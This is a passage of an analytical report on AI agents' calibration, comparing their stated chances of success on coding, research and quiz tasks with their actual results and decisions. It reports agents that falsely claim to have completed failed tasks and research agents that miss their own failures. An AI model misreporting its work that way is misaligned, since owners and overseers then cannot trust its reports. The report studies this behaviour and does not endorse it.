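
Noise also leads agents to decline tasks worth attempting. If the true chance of success is 0.6 on every task and the agent's estimates are 0.4 or 0.8 at random, it declines 50 tasks that would have earned 20 cents each on average.

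Hogarth and Karelaia built a model of business entry around this effect. Each person has an imperfect impression of their own skill and succeeds only if their true skill is above a cut-off. In the toughest market they simulated, only the most skilled 16% of people could succeed. Even when the correlation between impression and true skill was 0.9, and people judged their skill correctly on average, 8% of entrants failed. With a correlation of 0.5, 22% of entrants failed even though people on average underrated their skill by a wide margin.

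The people in this model are more careful than the agent with 100 tasks, because they know how unreliable their impressions are and allow for it before deciding. When their impressions are unbiased, their entries therefore make money on average despite the failures. Hogarth and Karelaia call the share of entrants who fail "excess entry", but a market can have many failures without having too many entrants. Their result is still a reason not to treat a high failure rate, or the high confidence of people whose businesses failed, as proof of bias.

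The model also shows why raising or lowering confidence is a poor remedy for noise. In the toughest market, moving from strong underconfidence to strong overconfidence reduced the share of people who wrongly stayed out from 15.8% to 12.8%, but more of the entrants failed. Better information about one's own skill reduced both kinds of mistake. An agent that can't get better information can still pull its estimates towards the base rate. In the example with 100 tasks, where the base rate is 0.4, an agent that moved each estimate more than halfway towards that rate would decline every task.

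Another model, in *The Impact of Learning and Overconfidence on Entrepreneurial Entry and Exit*, extends the point to people who learn as they go. Its simulated entrepreneurs update their beliefs correctly before and after entering, but an outsider may see them as overconfident and slow to quit.

These models show that noise could explain failed entry, but not how much of it noise actually explains. Artinger and Powell (2016), in *Entrepreneurial failure*, compared random errors with psychological explanations such as overconfidence and neglect of competitors. Their experiment covered several types of market, and excess entry was greatest in the entrepreneurial ones, according to a summary from Warwick Business School. Both confidence and fallible judgement played a significant part in people's decisions to enter, so noise seems to be one cause of excess entry.

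In this report, noise counts as a kind of belief error because each estimate is wrong even if the average is right. But it needs a different correction from overconfidence because there is no average error to subtract.

### Splitting the loss

It is possible to put a figure on how much of a loss comes from the estimate and how much from the choice. Let v(p) stand for the expected value of an attempt, pR − (1 − p)L − c. Let A(q) be the action that follows from the agent's estimate, with 1 for attempting and 0 for declining. It is 1 when q is above the threshold t. Let a be what the agent actually does, again 1 or 0. An agent that knew p would attempt the task only if v(p) was positive, so it would earn max(0, v(p)), which means v(p) or zero, whichever is larger. The real agent earns a·v(p). The difference has two parts:

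Belief loss = max(0, v(p)) − A(q)·v(p)

Choice loss = (A(q) − a)·v(p)

Belief loss is what the agent would lose by following its own estimate. Choice loss is the additional loss from departing from that estimate. Their sum is the total loss, because the A(q) terms cancel.

Take a repair on the dollar contract with a true chance of 0.22. An attempt loses 56 cents on average, so the best decision is to decline. Here are three ways an agent could handle it:

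| Estimate q | Action that follows from q | Actual action | Belief loss | Choice loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | attempt | attempt | $0.56 | $0 | $0.56 |
| 0.40 | decline | attempt | $0 | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| 0.77 | attempt | decline | $0.56 | −$0.56 | $0 |

The agents in the top two rows do the same thing and lose the same amount, so their results alone can't show which of them has the bad estimate. A more accurate estimate would prevent the loss for the agent that estimated 0.77. It wouldn't help the agent that estimated 0.40, because that estimate, though off by 0.18, was already below the threshold for attempting the task.

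In the bottom row, the agent overestimates its chances but doesn't act on its estimate, so the two errors cancel and it makes the right decision. If a developer trained this agent to follow its estimates and did nothing else, it would start losing 56 cents per repair. Choice loss can therefore be negative, whereas belief loss is never below zero.

With 100 tasks and random estimates, the whole $10 is belief loss. Fischbacher and Thöni's students are closer to the middle row, if they understood that the draw was random.

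### What the split needs

A researcher has to know the payoffs to use these formulas, because otherwise almost any attempt can look reasonable. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.40 chance of success and goes ahead. If success gains a dollar and failure loses a dollar, the agent is making a choice error. If success gains two dollars instead, the threshold drops to one-third and the agent is right to try. Researchers who study real businesses rarely know what success is worth to the owner, which is why their data fit so many explanations.

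The researcher also needs the agent to give an estimate separately from its choice. Inferring the estimate from the choice assumes that the agent makes no choice errors. Cain and colleagues could detect such errors because they had people's forecasts as well as their decisions.

Measuring belief loss also requires p, or a good estimate of it from repeated attempts at the same task. Someone also has to run the tasks the agent declined, because any missed opportunities would be among them. This is difficult with people, who can't, for example, open the same restaurant many times.

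Even then, a person may not act on the estimate they stated. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) had people play simple two-player games in which each tried to anticipate the other's move. Players stated the chance that their opponent would make a particular move, and did so five times for the same game without learning any results in between. On average, a player's answers covered a range of 23 percentage points. A swing of that size around 0.5 would turn an attempt into a refusal on the dollar contract.

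When a player's stated belief changed, their move tended to change with it, so the beliefs themselves must have been shifting, though some of this variation could be careless reporting. Friedman and Ward also found that ignoring the noise in beliefs worsened their predictions of people's moves about as much as ignoring the noise in choices. In one of the two player roles, people whose beliefs fell within a certain range picked the worse option more often than the better one, which is hard to attribute to random slips.

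In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, first circulated in 2018 as *Elusive Beliefs*, Wolff and Folli suggest that the shifting occurs because people hold a spread of plausible estimates rather than a single one, and draw from it each time they need a number. During a conversation, someone might give their football team a 60% chance of winning and accept a bet, then put the chance at 33% on the way home without having learned anything new.

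In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people chose one of four boxes and won seven euros if an earlier participant had chosen a different one. Their best choice was the box they thought the earlier participant was least likely to have picked. When the probabilities they stated implied a single best box, people chose it 68.4% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random. Earlier studies of other games found rates between 52% and 89%. In a further experiment, Wolff and Folli asked people for the same estimates twice, a few seconds apart, and often got different answers.

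They also varied how many past choices people saw, from none to 360. More data made no difference to consistency overall. Consistency rose when the data matched a person's stated belief and fell when the data favoured a different box.

With two options, the theory gives a simple formula. Let ε be the chance that a single draw falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The stated estimate and the choice agree when both draws are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

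(1 − ε)² + ε²

If ε is 0.2, they agree 68% of the time. The other 32% of cases look like choice errors, even though the person always acted on their belief at that moment.

The loss formulas handle this problem better than a count of mismatches does. In the example of 100 tasks with a true chance of 0.4, suppose the agent forms a new random estimate of 0.2 or 0.6 every time it considers a task. A tester asks for its estimate, then lets it decide. In about 25 cases the agent states 0.2 but attempts the task, which adds $5 in total to the choice loss. In about 25 others it states 0.6 but declines, which subtracts $5 in total. Half of the choices contradict the stated estimate, yet the choice loss is zero and the belief loss is $10, which correctly identifies the estimates as the problem. If the agent had a real bias towards attempting tasks, it would attempt after stating 0.2 more often than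 it declined after stating 0.6.

Fischbacher and Thöni's data show such a pull. In the groups of seven, students made 630 decisions. They expected fewer than three rivals in 86 of them, which made entering worthwhile. In another 221 they expected exactly three, which made entering only slightly worse than staying out. If they had entered in all of these cases and no others, there would have been 307 entries, but they entered 370 times. Fresh guesses about the rivals before each decision would not explain the difference, because they would not raise the total on average.

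## Whether AI agents overestimate their chances of success

One advantage of studying AI agents rather than business owners is that a researcher can ask an agent for an estimate, have it attempt the task whatever it answered, and repeat the task as often as the budget allows. Studies of entrepreneurs mostly include people who went ahead. Those people can look overconfident because of noise alone, since people whose estimates happen to be too high are more likely to go ahead. In the coding experiments below, the agents attempted every task, including those they gave a low chance of success, so this selection effect can't explain an average estimate that is too high.

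### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each problem in one attempt, told it not to solve the problem yet, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. The models attempted the problems in a separate step.

Every tested model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank with each step up in general ability among the Claude models, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models predicted better than chance which problems they would solve. Most Claude models were worse at this, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models, though only the Claude models seemed to improve as they became more capable. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model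 will predict its own success more accurately.

Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning for these judgements, because a model that could reason first might solve the whole task and then rate its solution instead of forecasting its chance of success. An agent in ordinary use would usually be able to reason before accepting a task.

Kaddour and colleagues gave their agents much more information. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs in which the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. Before each repair, an agent could read the issue and search the code and its version history, but could not run or edit anything. Another agent running the same model then attempted the repair, and other agents rated it during the work and at the end. The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in parentheses.

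| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

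Before starting work, GPT's and Claude's estimates of their chances of success were at least twice the true rate. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they could hardly distinguish riskier tasks from safer ones.

The AUROC figures are much less certain than the averages. With 100 tasks, and only 22 successes in Gemini's case, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's estimates before starting work is 0.50 to 0.75, and Claude's is 0.49 to 0.78. Either model might have been unable to rank the tasks, or fairly good at it. Barkan and colleagues' larger sample makes some ability more likely, at least on short problems.

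In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) came closer to measuring p itself. They ran three models up to 32 times on each of 189 command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or processing data. Before the runs, they showed each model only the task description and averaged five estimates of p per task. One of the models, GLM-5.2, is large and has freely available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

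| Model | Success, easier set | Excess | Success, harder set | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The models' estimates were lower on the second set, which was harder. Qwen's success rate fell by about 20 points and its average estimate by about 17. Its estimates for single tasks were sometimes badly wrong. Qwen and GLM both estimated an 88% chance of success on a task about login tokens, which GLM solved in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, Qwen estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

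### As the work goes on

Barkan and colleagues expected a model's estimates to improve as it learned more about its task. To test this, they gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, and after each one it had to estimate its chance of success. The instructions stressed that accurate estimates mattered more than the repair.

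All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than models that didn't.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Their estimates initially climbed faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups, but the estimates for the failed tasks eventually caught up. Several Sonnet models' rankings improved again when they were asked to reflect on what they had submitted. Across all ten models, though, only four settings showed a clearly better AUROC at the end than after the first tool call.

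In Kaddour and colleagues' study, by contrast, the agents' estimates of their chances fell as they worked. Claude's fell so far that, three-quarters of the way through, it was underestimating its chances by 10 points. The paper's abstract describes all the results as showing overconfidence, but this one shows underconfidence.

The growing doubt did little to distinguish repairs that would succeed from those that would fail. Average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's estimates dropped slightly more for the successes (46 points) than for the failures (38).

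The two studies probably disagree partly because of who made the estimates. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to read the unfinished work and consider, among other things, whether it showed signs of confusion. A half-done repair may look bad to that second agent even when it is likely to succeed. The tasks and most of the models also differed, so these results cannot isolate the cause.

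Confidence rose again once the patch was finished. One task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it couldn't be sure of the setting's exact name without an outside reference. The agent that reviewed the finished patch saw tidy, sensible code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

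Agents can rate finished work well in other settings. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, none of the signals the researchers tried averaged above 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about a line they later dropped. An agent can also check its answer against the clues in the question, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could not run any tests. A good signal at the last step comes too late to help an agent decide whether to attempt a task, because it has already spent the money.

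AI agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false claims of completion in thousands of recorded runs. They occurred in 45% to 48% of failures in some settings, but only 3% in a telecom setting where the agent shared control. Among coding agents that explicitly reported how a task had gone, the figure was 76%. An owner who relies on false reports will overestimate the agent's success rate, although the reports are not themselves probability estimates.

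### Research agents that miss their own failures

Longer projects give an agent more chances to notice that it is failing. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) removed the method from each of five published machine-learning papers and asked agents to invent something better than the older methods that remained. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the method from the paper.

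Garikaparthi and colleagues list "overconfidence in weak hypotheses" among the recurring failures. The agents tended to settle on one idea early and keep varying it. On one problem, more than 20 runs produced the same basic recipe under different names. When the researchers gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, most made no further progress and spent the extra time on retries.

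Some agents also waited on work that had already failed. One started a training job and sent more than 55 messages checking on it over ten minutes. The log kept showing the same line, but the agent never noticed that training had stalled. Another got an error message, kept waiting over the next 22 messages, and then got the same error again.

It is unclear how much of this is overconfidence, because nobody asked the agents to estimate their chances and they could not decline the task. In separate runs, the researchers told the agent the main idea of the paper's own method. Several of those runs still scored below the older methods, so carrying out an idea was at least as big a problem as choosing one. One agent also erred in the opposite direction and cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty, which looks more like poor monitoring than optimism.

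### How old the tested models are

The models in the two main coding studies are about a year behind those now in use. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the oldest date from 2024. The three models Kaddour and colleagues tested came out around the end of 2025, and ResearchGym used models from the same period. GLM-5.2, which is more recent, was the least overconfident of the models in *Blind Spots*.

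In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested later models by having agents rebuild computer programs from scratch and then score their own work from 0 to 100, without seeing the tests that determined the real score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, with some scores in the mid-90s for programs that earned less than 50. But Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points.

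These are ratings of finished work, so they don't show what the same models would have predicted beforehand. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but asked them to forecast their running time, not their success. Applying Gemini 3 Pro's 77-point excess to any of these models would be a mistake. Opus 5's modest scores suggest that the excess varies a lot between models.

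### What subtraction can and can't fix

Before starting work, GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated its chances of success by an average of 35 percentage points. Subtracting 35 points from each estimate would correct the average but leave the AUROC at 0.62.

Kaddour and colleagues also corrected GPT's ratings of finished patches, using Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from the stated estimates to the actual results. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated chance and the success rate among tasks with similar estimates, fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the corrected estimates were no more useful than the originals for identifying the patches that would fail.

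The dollar contract shows what each defect costs. Take 100 tasks with GPT's 35% success rate, and suppose that the evidence for successes and for failures follows two bell curves of equal width. The middle rows assume perfectly corrected estimates:

| Agent | Tasks accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | −$30 |
| Corrected estimates, AUROC 0.62 | about 7 | about $0.70 |
| Corrected estimates, AUROC 0.84 | about 29 | about $13 |
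| Perfect foresight | 35 | $35 |

Correcting the overestimate saves the $30, but the agent still earns almost none of the possible profit. Its estimates only weakly separate the tasks it would solve from those it would fail (AUROC 0.62), so it gives hardly any task a better than even chance of success. It therefore turns down almost every task, including most of the 35 it would have solved.

An AUROC of 0.84 is a realistic target for predictions made before work starts, at least on some benchmarks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached 0.841 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified using only fixed task properties. The result may not hold on SWE-bench Pro, but it suggests that a good deal about a task's difficulty can be predicted in advance.

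To decide whether to attempt a task, an agent needs to predict which tasks it is likely to fail. Predicting which of several attempts at the same task will fail is much harder, and the decision doesn't require it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports results on both for small Qwen2.5 agents doing simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, the agents' confidence distinguished success from failure across tasks with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 across attempts at the same task. The first result is the relevant one for deciding whether to attempt a task, so weak discrimination on coding tasks isn't a fixed limit of language models.

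Correcting these overestimates by subtraction requires knowing how much to subtract. Before starting work, the models overestimated their chances of success by between 13 points (GLM-5.2) and 77 points (Gemini). GPT-5.2-Codex's overestimate fell from 35 points before the work to 12 points three-quarters of the way through, so a correction learned at one stage would be wrong at another. However, each model's overestimate differed by only two or three points between the two sets of command-line tasks, so a correction learned on one set would have worked on the other.

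### Neglect, or some other source of optimism

These agents' estimates would have scored better if they had used base rates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives the base rate b for every task scores b(1 − b). For GPT-5.2-Codex that is 0.23, while its actual estimates before the work scored 0.33. The figures are 0.20 and 0.34 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.77 for Gemini. Even GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier command-line tasks, where giving its own success rate for every task would have scored 0.20.

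The high estimates from Kaddour and colleagues' agents don't show that the agents neglected a base rate, and could have several other causes. The agents could read a project's version history, but they weren't given a record of how earlier AI repairs had gone. They could have given a base rate too little weight only if they had learned one in training.

The agents may have used a base rate for the wrong class. SWE-bench Pro is a difficult benchmark. If ordinary repairs succeed about two-thirds of the time, an agent that can't tell how unusual these tasks are might reasonably estimate 64% or 70%. Moore and Cain's account of easy and hard quizzes predicts the same pattern in people, who guess too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. The self-scores in *AgentTime* fit this pattern. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on the rebuilt programs and mostly rated itself too low. On one program, it and GPT-5.6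 Sol both guessed about 70% but actually scored 7% and 14.5%. A wrong base rate doesn't explain every case, since Gemini's 99% is too high for almost any class of repairs, and GLM-5.2 was overconfident even on tasks it usually solved.

Forecasts of running time also suggest that agents rely on a general figure. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted that most programs would take roughly an hour and a half. Opus averaged 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5. People who neglect the reference class usually underestimate how long a task will take, but GPT-5.5 overestimated it, and both models' forecasts hardly varied from task to task. The models seem to have relied too heavily on a typical case, which was the wrong one for GPT-5.5.

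That typical case may not be specific to the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour fit smaller models about as well as they fit the models that made them. Those predictions concern tendencies such as flattering the user, not the chance of finishing a repair. Still, an agent that estimates its chances from a general picture of AI assistants would miss the ways it is better or worse than they are.

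*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes inflated confidence to a tendency to justify actions the agent has already chosen. This could explain why the Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked, but it can't explain high estimates made before any action.

Favouritism towards their own work is a poor explanation for agents' overestimates. In a test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate their own and each other's patches. Both models overestimated both sets. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's, by 19 points.

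Finally, an agent may not act on the probability it states. Kaddour and colleagues describe Gemini's 99% as a reluctance to express uncertainty, which could be a habit of wording. If so, the agent might still turn down a bad contract.

A simple first test for neglect would copy the survey of business owners, who rated their own chances far above those of businesses like theirs. The researcher would ask the agent how likely it is to complete this repair and, in a separate conversation, what share of similar repairs such an agent completes. If the agent answers 70% to both questions, its base rate is wrong. If it answers 70% for this repair and 30% for similar ones, and can't identify anything that makes this one easier, it is neglecting its base rate.

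A stronger test would change the base rate and keep the task the same. The researcher would first run many tasks to find some that the agent reliably solves and some that it reliably fails, then sort them into two pools. One pool would contain 30% solvable tasks and the other 70%, with some tasks appearing in both. The researcher would tell the agent the pool's success rate before each estimate. Moving from the first pool to the second multiplies the odds of success by (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or about 5.4. An agent that gives a task a 50% chance of success in the first pool should therefore give the same task about 84% in the second. If the agent raises its estimate only to 55%, it is neglecting the pool's success rate.

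The agent would also have to repeat the success rate, to rule out that it had missed it. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that models can accurately report performance figures they have received and still struggle to judge themselves from experience. A third group should see an irrelevant percentage in the same place, because an estimate may shift towards any number in the prompt.

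## Whether AI agents act on their own estimates

Nobody offered Gemini 3 Pro a contract it could turn down, so its 99% estimates don't show whether it would have accepted one. Two research groups collected both an estimate and a decision for each task, and their conclusions seem opposed. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions mostly follow from their estimates, while Wang and colleagues found that models answered many questions they should have skipped given their own estimates.

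### Contracts at fixed stakes

In their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model 512 different sequences of nine coding jobs on the dollar contract. For each job, the model wrote its chance of success as a percentage and then yes or no.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers tested whether those decisions were rational given the percentages. They first grouped the contracts by the model's wealth at the time of the offer, meaning its profit so far, which could range from −8 to 8 dollars. For each level of wealth, they then looked for the threshold percentage that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. They used separate thresholds because a person with money in hand may reasonably take different risks from a person in debt. The thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

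From the thresholds they worked back to a utility function, which gives the value an agent places on each level of wealth. An agent whose estimate sits exactly on its threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If p_T(w) is the threshold at wealth w and u(w) is the utility of that wealth, then

p_T(w) × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = [1 − p_T(w)] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one at a time. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.7 at every level. At w = 0 the equation becomes 0.7 = −0.3·u(−1), so u(−1) is −2.33, and losing a dollar changes utility more than twice as much as gaining one. At w = 1 the equation gives u(2) = 1.43, so the second dollar adds 0.43 times as much utility as the first.

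For every model, the recovered utility rose with wealth and was risk-averse at all levels, though most models were less risk-averse once they were more than two dollars down. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models were approximately rational and that their poor results came from estimates that were too high, which would make the problem almost entirely belief error.

The utility function adds less to this case than it seems to. Rearranging the equation gives

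u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p_T(w)) / p_T(w)] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The fraction is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so every extra dollar must add some utility, and any agent with thresholds in that range would pass this part of the test. The fraction is below 1 exactly when the threshold is above 0.5, so "risk-averse" here means only that a model accepted a contract at better than even odds. It may have done so because it was averse to risk, because its instructions told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, or because it had learned to discount its own percentages.

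The conclusion therefore depends on how well the thresholds fit the decisions, and the method favors a good fit because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the decisions. A model that accepts 95% of its contracts will score at least 95% with a threshold set below all its estimates, even if those estimates have no effect on its choices. The reported figure also gives each wealth level equal weight, although a wealth of 8 dollars is possible in only two of the 512 sequences. But some models declined many contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was declining about half by the fifth offer, and a threshold that sorts such mixed decisions well is evidence that the model's estimates and choices are related.

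These results still include a choice error. The instructions set profit as the goal, which makes the right threshold 0.5, so a model that declines a job it gives a 65% chance of success is acting against its own estimate. If the true chance is 30%, the error saves the model 40 cents, so its choice loss is negative.

### Penalties that rise a thousandfold

Wang and colleagues published their test, RiskEval, in January 2026. A model gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and scored zero for abstaining. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which raised the ideal confidence threshold for answering, λ/(1 + λ), from 9% to 99%. They told the model the penalty but not the threshold.

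The ten models kept answering nearly everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so they were not raising it to justify answering. The hardest questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. At penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions on that exam agreed with their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time.

The researchers then decided for the models which answers to keep, discarding any whose stated confidence was below λ/(1 + λ). The table gives results for six of the models on the same exam, again at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which makes them comparable across penalties. A model that abstained on every question would score zero.

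| Model | Average confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

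The gap between the last two columns is choice loss as defined earlier, because the estimates are the same in both and only the decision differs. Any score below zero in the last column is belief loss, because the rule followed the stated estimates exactly and abstaining every time would have scored better. The full belief loss is slightly larger, since perfect estimates would also have gained up to 0.09 per question at these penalties from the questions a model got right. Choice loss is clearly the larger part for eight of the ten models, and it is nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash loses more through its estimates.

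The share of decisions that fit a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how well it decides when to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest share but the worst score after correction, because it states near-certain confidence, which makes answering almost any question consistent with its estimates. GPT-5-nano shows the reverse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its average stated confidence there was 81%, but it was right much more often than that. At high penalties, only 2% of its decisions fitted its confidence, yet enforcing the threshold slightly lowered its score, so it did better by not following its own estimates.

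Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence when deciding and to abstain if it wasn't high enough, but this changed almost nothing. They attribute the result to a deep habit of answering. They may be right, but both versions of the prompt also told the model to provide its best answer, which could have discouraged it from abstaining.

The added sentence also left the model to work out the threshold itself. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) suggests that this step is part of the problem. Its experiments used separate prompts for answering the question, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value, which substantially improved the results of both ordinary and reasoning models at high stakes. At low stakes, where a guess has a positive expected reward, the paper recommends removing the option to refuse.

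All ten RiskEval models date from 2025, and the ones from OpenAI and Google are those companies' smaller models. The size of the choice loss may well differ in current models.

### How both results can be true

A coding agent might accept any job it gives more than a 70% chance of success, whatever the stakes. On the dollar contract, the method in Barkan and colleagues' appendix would find a stable threshold and classify the agent as rational and somewhat averse to risk. If a failed repair instead cost $9, t would rise to 0.9. The agent would still accept a repair it gives an 80% chance of success, and so would look reckless in RiskEval. By its own estimate, it would lose a dollar on average on that repair (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

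Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes fixed and inferred the utility function from the model's choices, so a model with any steady threshold would pass. Wang and colleagues fixed the utility function beforehand and checked whether the model's threshold moved with it. A model can pass the first test and fail the second if it chooses consistently at one set of stakes but doesn't adjust when they change.

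That can't be the full explanation, since the models in RiskEval answered almost everything and some models in the contract experiment turned down half their work. The prompts' wording probably contributed, because one urged caution and the other asked for a best answer. The decisions also differ, because a model declines a contract before starting the job, while a model that abstains from a question may have to discard an answer it has already worked out.

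The format of the reply also matters. Barkan and colleagues had the model write its percentage and its decision on a single line, number first, with no reasoning in between. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so one that has just written "40%" will tend to write "NO" next, even if it would have taken the job without being asked for a number. In RiskEval's prompt, the request for an answer came before the request for a confidence level. Some of the agreement in the contract experiment may come from asking for the number first.

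A cleaner experiment would ask for the estimate in one conversation and offer the contract in another, with the loss on failure set at $1, $3 or $9. The estimated chance of success needed to accept should then rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. An agent that accepts the same jobs at all three losses is making choice errors, even if its decisions look consistent at any one of them.

### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

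Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did separate the estimate from the decision. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, and ran the experiment in four phases:

1. The models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled so that it matched the model's accuracy on other questions.
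2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt urged caution, warned that some questions might have no correct answer, and told the models to abstain if no answer was clearly correct.
3. The researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Google's Gemma 3, to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The models received an explicit threshold, from 0% to 100%, and an instruction to abstain when their confidence was below it.

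A model's confidence in phase 1 predicted which questions it would skip in phase 2 far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. For GPT-4o, ten extra points of confidence lowered the chance of skipping by about 12 points. But confidence alone gave a fit of only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so much of the skipping had other causes.

| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Phase 4 threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident |
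|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 | 27% | 38% | 54% |

The third column shows how differently models behave when the stakes aren't specified. Gemma would answer at a confidence level at which GPT-4o abstained most of the time.

In phase 4, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, which the models in RiskEval did not do. This is probably because they were given the threshold itself, while RiskEval's models were given a penalty and had to derive the threshold from it. Still, the four models followed the threshold only loosely. A model that followed it exactly would have 80% in the last column. All four are lower, so they were too cautious when their confidence was 80%. For example, if GPT-4o were told to answer whenever it was more than 60% sure, it would skip more than half of the questions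 on which its confidence was 80%.

With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The results therefore show that several models can act on their confidence when given prompts that elicit this behaviour.

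Phase 3 is the most direct evidence that something like confidence causes the decision. The researchers computed the average difference in Gemma's internal activity between questions on which it strongly favored an answer over abstaining and questions on which it barely did. Adding that difference to the model's activity as it processed new questions cut abstention from about 28% to 7.0%, while subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

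It is harder to tell how much of that difference comes from confidence in the answer. The researchers defined confidence as the gap between the model's support for its best answer and its support for abstaining, so it may partly reflect a general inclination to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, but that measure includes the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain.

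### Is the stated estimate the real one?

So far, this report has treated the percentage a model states as its estimate q. If the model acts on a different estimate, what looks like an error in its choice could be an error in the percentage it reported. Barkan et al. and Wang et al. both acknowledge this possibility.

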